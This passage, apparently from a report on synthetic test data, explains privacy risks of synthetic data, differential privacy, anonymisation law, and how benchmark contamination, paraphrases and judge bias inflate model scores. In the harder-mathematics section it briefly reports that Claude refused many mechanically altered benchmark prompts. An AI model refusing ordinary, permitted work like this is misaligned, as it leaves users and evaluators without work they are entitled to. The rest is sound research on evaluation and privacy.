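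Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found a real case of this in a US census sample. Only one person in the sample had "Holland-Netherlands" as their country of origin. That value appeared in 92% of CTGAN's synthetic datasets when its training data included the person's record, and in none when the record was left out. All of those datasets passed the distance test.

The problem affected more than one person. The researchers used three older generators on three datasets to produce thousands of synthetic datasets, and in seven of the nine combinations every synthetic dataset passed. In one combination, they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data. The attack had an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. The average distance was unrelated to how exposed a person was, so it didn't work even as a rough guide.

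Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, several of whom work for the synthetic-data company Aindo, later reported more favourable results. They mixed known numbers of training records into a dataset and checked whether privacy measures responded. Their version of the distance measure rose from about 0 when they leaked no records to 1 when they leaked them all. It was between 0.48 and 0.57 for the generator they had overtrained.

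The two studies are compatible because the distance measure detects large-scale copying, while the leak in the census case came from a single value in a single record, which a percentile or an average will hide. Other work supports the criticism. *Synth-MIA* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a distance measure and the success of the best attack. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of privacy experts advised against using similarity alone as evidence of privacy.

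Researchers still judge privacy by how close synthetic data is to the real data. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) counts synthetic patient data as private if it is less than 90% closer to the real data than random data would be, but says this threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

### What differential privacy promises

Distances and attacks examine a dataset after a generator has produced it. Differential privacy instead limits what the generator can learn from any one record. For every possible output,

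P(output, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output, without the record) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε, the privacy budget, sets how much one record may change the odds, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The table ignores δ and shows how sure an attacker could become that someone is in the data, if they start out thinking it as likely as not.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
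|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,980 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far below them. But at an ε of 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. Pilgram and colleagues found ε values from 0.1 to above 18 in industry and government. The panel recommended that developers test differentially private data with the same attacks as any other data, unless ε is close to zero.

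Differential privacy protects whatever its designer defines as one record. If a record is a single chat and a customer has had ten, the maximum factor by which that customer's data can change the probability of any output can grow from e^ε to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 1. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups. If the chats show that customers on an old plan are mostly pensioners, anyone can infer that a customer on that plan is probably a pensioner, even if that customer has never contacted support.

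A common way to generate text under differential privacy is to build the limit into training:

1. The program takes a random batch of real chats and works out how each one would change the model.
2. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no chat can have a large influence.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise and updates the model.
4. It repeats this many times while keeping a running total of the privacy budget spent.
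5. The finished model writes as many synthetic chats as the company wants, at no further cost to privacy.

Another method leaves the model unchanged. The program puts different real chats into many separate prompts, then adds noise as it combines the resulting predictions for the next word. With either method, pasting another real chat into the final prompt would bypass the protection.

Flawed software can also undermine the guarantee of differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators at an ε of 0.1, which should have guaranteed every patient a privacy gain of at least 0.89. But two of the five outlier patients in the hospital data had a gain below 0.1, because the programs had read the range of each column and the list of possible categories directly from the private data without adding noise. After the researchers fixed this, most of the outliers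 had the guaranteed protection.

### The cases a tester wants most

A tester learns most from unusual cases. Suppose one customer wrote to the help-desk company as the executor of her brother's estate, to recover a website he had registered under a stage name. An assistant that handles routine refunds well might fail badly on a request like hers. But the details would identify her to anyone who knew her brother. Under a strict privacy budget, the generator has to behave almost as if she had never written, so her case is among the first to disappear from the test set.

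In a study of hospital records by Stadler and colleagues, adding one unusual patient to the real training data made a classifier 19 percentage points more likely to assess a similar patient correctly. The benefit was only 2 points when the classifier trained on differentially private synthetic data with an ε of 1.

Average accuracy fell less, and the loss shrank as the dataset grew. The classifier sorted patients into five levels of mortality risk. With 1,000 records, it was right 72.2% of the time when trained on real data, 68.0% on ordinary synthetic data, and 62.0% on differentially private synthetic data with an ε of 10. With 5,000 records, the two kinds of synthetic data gave nearly equal accuracy, at 68.9% and 68.4%. These experiments used synthetic data for training, but patterns too faint for a model to learn from will also be missing from synthetic test data. More data doesn't solve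 the problem for rare patients, because differential privacy limits each person's influence however many others are in the dataset.

Even the range of the data can reveal information about a person, because the largest hospital bill belongs to one patient. When the researchers took the range of charges from another year's records, the average accommodation charge in the private synthetic data was wrong by about $621,000. Taking the range from the real data reduced the error to $34,000, but three of the five outliers then had a privacy gain of no more than 0.35, whatever the value of ε.

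The company's best option is to invent its rare cases. A support expert can write "a relative needs access to a dead customer's account" as a specification, and a model that has never been given the executor's chat can supply the names and circumstances. The resulting item tests the same skill, but the company loses any complication that nobody thought to put in the specification.

### When the law treats synthetic data as personal

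Plasencia Palacios and colleagues explain that generating synthetic data from personal data counts as processing personal data under the GDPR. The company therefore needs a legal basis for that step even if the result is anonymous. The result is itself personal data if anyone could identify a person in it by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology.

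The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, is revising its advice on this question. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted on 7 July and put out for consultation until 30 October, define data as anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, the help-desk company still has the original chats, so it might recognise a customer whom an outside researcher could not. The final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion, under which the test is whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them.

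British regulators are similarly cautious. ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, discusses synthetic data as one of these technologies, but using one doesn't make data anonymous. PHG Foundation's *Are synthetic health data ‘personal data’?*, a report commissioned by the UK medicines regulator, found that regulators and lawyers in Britain and the EU presume synthetic data generated from real patients' records is personal data unless its owner can show that the risk of identification is remote.

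The EU AI Act mentions synthetic data as an alternative to the sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, that developers may need to check a high-risk system for bias. Article 10 of the 2024 Act allowed them to use sensitive data only if they could not check for bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the regulation's new Article 4a, on bias detection, keeps that condition for providers of high-risk systems.

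The law therefore requires developers to consider synthetic data first, but it does not declare that data good enough. A developer might reasonably argue that it isn't, because the noise added for privacy weakens the signal from small groups, which a bias test has to examine. The developer would need evidence, such as a comparison on a small set of real records.

### Real conversations with the names removed

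An alternative is to keep the real chats and delete what identifies people, as OpenAI did for Deployment Simulation. This keeps the customers' real problems and wording, and the test doesn't depend on a generator's version of a typical customer. But even without names and addresses, the details of the executor's story would still identify her. If the company replaces names with codes, the chats remain personal data under British guidance, according to SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance*.

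Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data with a conventional anonymisation procedure based on one used by the English health service. It removes rare records, caps extreme values and groups the rest into broader categories. This procedure protected two of the five hospital outliers well but left the other three exposed, with privacy gains of 0.3 or less in at least one attack. Ordinary synthetic data raised the gains for those three to at least 0.48, but lowered the gain for one of the two well-protected patients from 1.0 to 0.62. The conventional procedure gave slightly higher accuracy, at 70.5% against 68.0%.

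The main advantage of de-identification is predictability, because the data's owner can see which records have been removed or changed. The comparison covers tables, though, and long chats are much harder to generalise or cap. It makes sense for the help-desk company to test on de-identified chats internally, limit access to a few people, and share only test items it wrote without using those chats.

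### Checks before sharing a test set

If the company does want to share items that a generator based on real chats, it should run several checks on the exact set it plans to release:

1. List everything the generator saw, including examples in prompts and the source of any column ranges or category lists.
2. Search the items for names, contact details, order numbers and long passages from the chats, then for any detail that occurs in only one customer's records. This finds copies, but not the faint traces that Meeus and colleagues detected.
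3. Plant invented chats before training and try to detect them afterwards. The best ones start like normal chats and end unusually. With 100 planted and 100 left out, chance alone will seldom give an AUROC above 0.58.
4. Run a membership inference attack on all the real records where possible. Pilgram and colleagues' panel advised against testing only people who seem vulnerable, and Yao, Krčo and colleagues found that a standard method of picking such people missed many who were exposed. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes an attack on tables that is about 200,000 times faster than training comparison generators.
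5. Use the synthetic data to predict a sensitive fact about customers in the original data and about customers kept out of it. If the predictions are equally good for both groups, they reflect a general pattern. If they are clearly better for customers in the data, and also accurate enough to be useful to an attacker, the set is leaking.
6. If the generator is differentially private, publish ε, δ and what counts as one record, and run the other checks anyway.

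There is no agreed threshold for acceptable privacy risk in synthetic data. The panel could not settle on one for membership inference, and *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* cites a 9% limit on disclosure risk that health regulators have suggested for certain uses. Even if one attack fails, another may still succeed, and the company can't recall a test set once others have downloaded it.

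## Does synthetic data keep tests out of training data?

A test set that anyone can download can also end up in the text that developers use to train the next models. A model that has trained on an item may recall the answer instead of working it out, so its score no longer shows how well it handles new questions. Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of unseen items correctly, a share *c* of the test is contaminated, and the model gets a share *r* of the contaminated items right. Then

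score = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *r*

If *a* is 70%, *c* is 30% and *r* is 95%, the score is 77.5%, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell the extra 7.5 points from better ability.

Training on test questions can raise a model's scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small open model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples alone. On two of the six, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

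Test items written after a model has finished training should be absent from its training data, provided they are really new. They must also be as hard as the items they replace. Generators make it practical to replace items for every round of testing. *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets* was an early proposal of this kind for sentence classification tests.

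### Two fresh versions of a school mathematics test

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard test of reasoning. In 2024, two teams suspected that models had trained on it, and each built a new version.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, making 50 versions of a 100-question test. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason.

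They also added clauses to the problems that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell for every model, in one case by over 65%.

Critics found weaknesses in the main result. Chance could explain the variation between versions that the researchers had emphasized, such as a gap of more than 12 points between one model's best and worst scores. A model that gets 80% of such questions right has a standard deviation of four points on a 100-question test, so a gap that size is unsurprising among 50 versions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. There was weak evidence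 of a drop across the models as a group.

The new questions also had larger numbers. In the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed, a number between 100 and 500 replaces the original problem's 62 toys. A post in ICLR Blogposts estimated that the larger numbers in this template would cut a small model's chance of correct arithmetic from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is most of the 5.9 points that the model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost on the whole test, though one template can't represent all 100.

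In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) confirmed that the numbers were larger across the dataset. They reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight. After they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in only four.

This doesn't rule out contamination in the other models. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a score inflated by five points could easily go unnoticed.

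Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care over difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

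The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more points (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which is consistent with partial memorisation. The leading models of the time lost few or none. Even Phi-2, which lost six points, still solved over half of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of its GSM8K score.

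GSM1k is stronger evidence of contamination than GSM-Symbolic because of its checks on difficulty. GSM1k contains no synthetic items, but a team could run the same checks on generated ones.

### Evidence on newer models

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. With the new clauses, scores fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the clauses were ambiguous, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses truly irrelevant, and on those the models lost at most two points, a drop that chance could explain.

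Faulty items may therefore explain much of the original drop. But the sample of 117 is too small to rule out a modest effect, and a second auditor kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%. The models' good scores on the ordinary GSM-Symbolic questions are also weaker evidence than they were in 2024, because those questions have been public since then and may be in the training data.

Results on harder mathematics are mixed:

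- *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaced the numbers in competition problems. On one set, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9% to 2.0% under a strict score that rewards consistency across versions of a problem, but only to 22.7% under a looser one. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 5% of its score on that set, but the strongest models lost up to 28% on harder sets.
- Hao (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in university competition problems or moved the problems to a different mathematical setting. All 18 models did worse, especially after a change of setting.
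- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of competition problems. Leading models mostly coped, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

These drops can have causes other than contamination. A model with an independent 80% chance on each of five versions would get all five right only 33% of the time, so a score that requires all five can fall even if the model has seen none of them. Moving a problem to another setting may make it harder, and scrambled text also tests reading. The safest conclusion is that leading models no longer depend on the familiar wording of easy problems, while smaller open models are more sensitive to changes. The evidence doesn't show how much of a high score on difficult problems comes from recall.

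### How contamination comes back

A generator that has memorised a benchmark may return one of its items when asked for a new one, just as it may repeat a customer's details. Filtering can make this worse. When Garg and colleagues kept only the programming problems that GPT-4o could solve and check, the remaining problems were less novel on the whole. They attribute this to memorisation, since the model does better on problems similar to those in its training data. Another possible reason is that unusual problems are harder even for a model that has memorised nothing.

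Paraphrases are a second route. Developers usually clean training data by searching for long runs of words or characters that also appear in a test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Consider this invented pair:

| Test item | Training example |
|---|---|
| A customer pays $18 a month for a plan and cancels after 5 months. The company refunds the last 2 months. How much has the plan cost the customer? | Mira's subscription was $18 monthly. She ended it when 5 months had passed and got back her payments for the final 2. What did she spend overall? |

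The answer to both is $54, by the same steps. But the longest run of words they share is "5 months", so even a filter that looked for shared runs of eight words would keep the training example.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues first showed how much training on paraphrased test items could inflate scores. They had a language model reword each test item until a word-overlap filter no longer caught it, then trained small models on the reworded items.

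| Test | Model | Before training | After training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores were about as high as GPT-4's. The experiment is a worst case, because the models trained on paraphrases of the whole test, and for MMLU they went through them 16 times. But milder cases occur by accident. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model. One asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*, an exercise so common that it may have appeared without anyone copying it.

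Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for this problem in Olmo 3, a recent model with public training data (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They searched all of the data from its later training stages and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. The standard filters they tried, even combined, would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

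The MBPP figure partly reflects how ordinary the exercises are, since almost any large collection of code includes, for example, a way to flatten a nested list. Some of the CodeForces matches may be false positives, because a judge model checked hundreds of candidates for each problem. A second, stronger model reviewed the matches to reduce such errors.

Semantic duplicates can also raise scores on test items that have no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed them into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Three small models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than the same models trained on clean data. The duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, which is a fairly high share. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the version trained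 on clean data got worse during training.

This result matters when synthetic training data and a synthetic test come from the same generator. Even if no item appears in both, the model has trained on the plots and question types that the generator produces most often. Some of what the model learns may be real skill. In a separate experiment, training on MBPP duplicates also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%. Training on MuSR duplicates did not improve its score on a different test of detective stories, but that test was so hard for Olmo that an improvement might not have shown up.

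A published synthetic test can end up in later training data like any other text, and so can rewordings of it. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), solution fragments, online discussions and other models' outputs can still contain clues to an answer after developers have removed the original question.

### Judges that favour their students

A score can also be inflated when no test item, or anything like one, has leaked. Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model then judges the student's work, it may prefer answers that resemble its own. This is related to self-bias, but the judge did not write the answers it favours. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the effect as follows:

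1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, which gave three students.
3. The students answered questions from two public benchmarks, and the three large models judged them in pairs.

For two students, each with its own teacher as judge, the preference leakage score is the average of

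(win rate from its own teacher − mean win rate from both teachers) / (mean win rate from both teachers)

Suppose each teacher prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons. Each student then has a mean win rate of 50%, and the score is 20%. A score of zero means the two judges agree on average.

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
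| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in four of the six cases and almost absent in the other two. All four large scores involve Gemini, so they may have more to do with how much Gemini's style differed from the others' than with a general rule about judges. The main experiment had no human ratings, so it shows that the judges disagreed in favour of their own students, but not which judge was more accurate.

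Judges less closely related to the teachers showed less bias. With the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% with judges from an older series. It was 5.2% when students learned from the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating their answers.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, one pair's score dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is a poor check.

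If the help-desk company trains its assistant on replies written by one vendor's model, it should use another vendor's model as the judge. New questions won't remove the judge's bias, because that bias comes from the style of the answers.

### What each defence misses

Regenerating test items with new names and numbers for each run stops a model from relying on memorised answers, but a model that has practised the template still has an advantage. GSM8K has training and test problems that differ only in their names and numbers, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether that counts as contamination. Templates also cover only a small part of the problems that people could write.

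Keeping a test set private prevents others from training on it, but testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its owner. Zhang and colleagues, who created the GSM1k test, thought that companies don't usually train on such material, but kept some problems in reserve in case they did. Privacy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. Zhang and colleagues discarded about a third of their first 2,108 problems because a second person reached a different answer, and users of a private test have to trust that someone made such checks. As the MuSR experiment shows, keeping a question secret gives less protection if the training data contains many others of the same kind.

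Test authors can put a marker string, which is a long random code, in every file of a test. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the code, and a model that can complete the code has probably trained on the files. This method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies or paraphrases a question in a forum post without the code.

Semantic search uses embeddings and can find paraphrases that word filters miss, but no single similarity threshold suits every subject. In MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check the closest matches, which worked well on pairs they had constructed. In real data, the search has to check many matches for each problem. Only 28% of CodeForces problems had a semantic duplicate as their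 closest match, while 76% had one among the closest 100 in each part of the data. The method also needs access to the training data, which most companies keep secret.

Programs such as PhantomWiki generate fictional worlds to test models on. A model can't have memorised the facts of a newly invented world, but it can train on other worlds from the same program and learn their sentence patterns and question types. Invented worlds also can't test what a model knows about the real world.

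### Comparing scores across versions

Regenerating a test makes scores harder to compare, because two versions are rarely equally hard. Some of the difference in difficulty comes from luck in which names and numbers are drawn. Suppose an assistant's score varies between draws with a standard deviation of three points. If the help-desk company tests two assistants on different draws, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of 4.2 points from luck alone. Averaging ten draws for each assistant reduces this to 1.3 points. Giving both assistants the same draws also helps, because an unusually hard draw then affects both.

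Averaging results over many generated versions of a test doesn't correct for a change in how the questions are generated. Mirzadeh and colleagues averaged results over 50 versions, but the numbers in the problems were still larger than in the originals. To detect such a shift, a company can include anchor items, which are questions that stay the same in every version. Suppose the old assistant scored 80% on last year's test and the new one scored 84% on this year's, but on the anchor items the old one scored 78% and the new one 79%. The new assistant is probably only about one point better, and this year's test about three points easier.

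The company needs many anchors. Suppose it has 100, and the new assistant gets six right that the old one missed but misses five that the old one got right. The margin of error on that one-point improvement is about 6.5 points. With 1,000 anchors and the same proportions, it is about two points. The anchors must also stay secret. If they leak into the new assistant's training data, its score on them will rise, and the company will conclude that this year's test is harder than it is.

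Zhang and colleagues also separated difficulty from contamination by giving both tests to GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K and so can't contain it. There was little difference between the scores. This check needs no anchors, but it is coarse because both models are weak by later standards. The help-desk company can do something similar by running its old assistant on the new version of the test, as long as the vendor still offers the model behind it.
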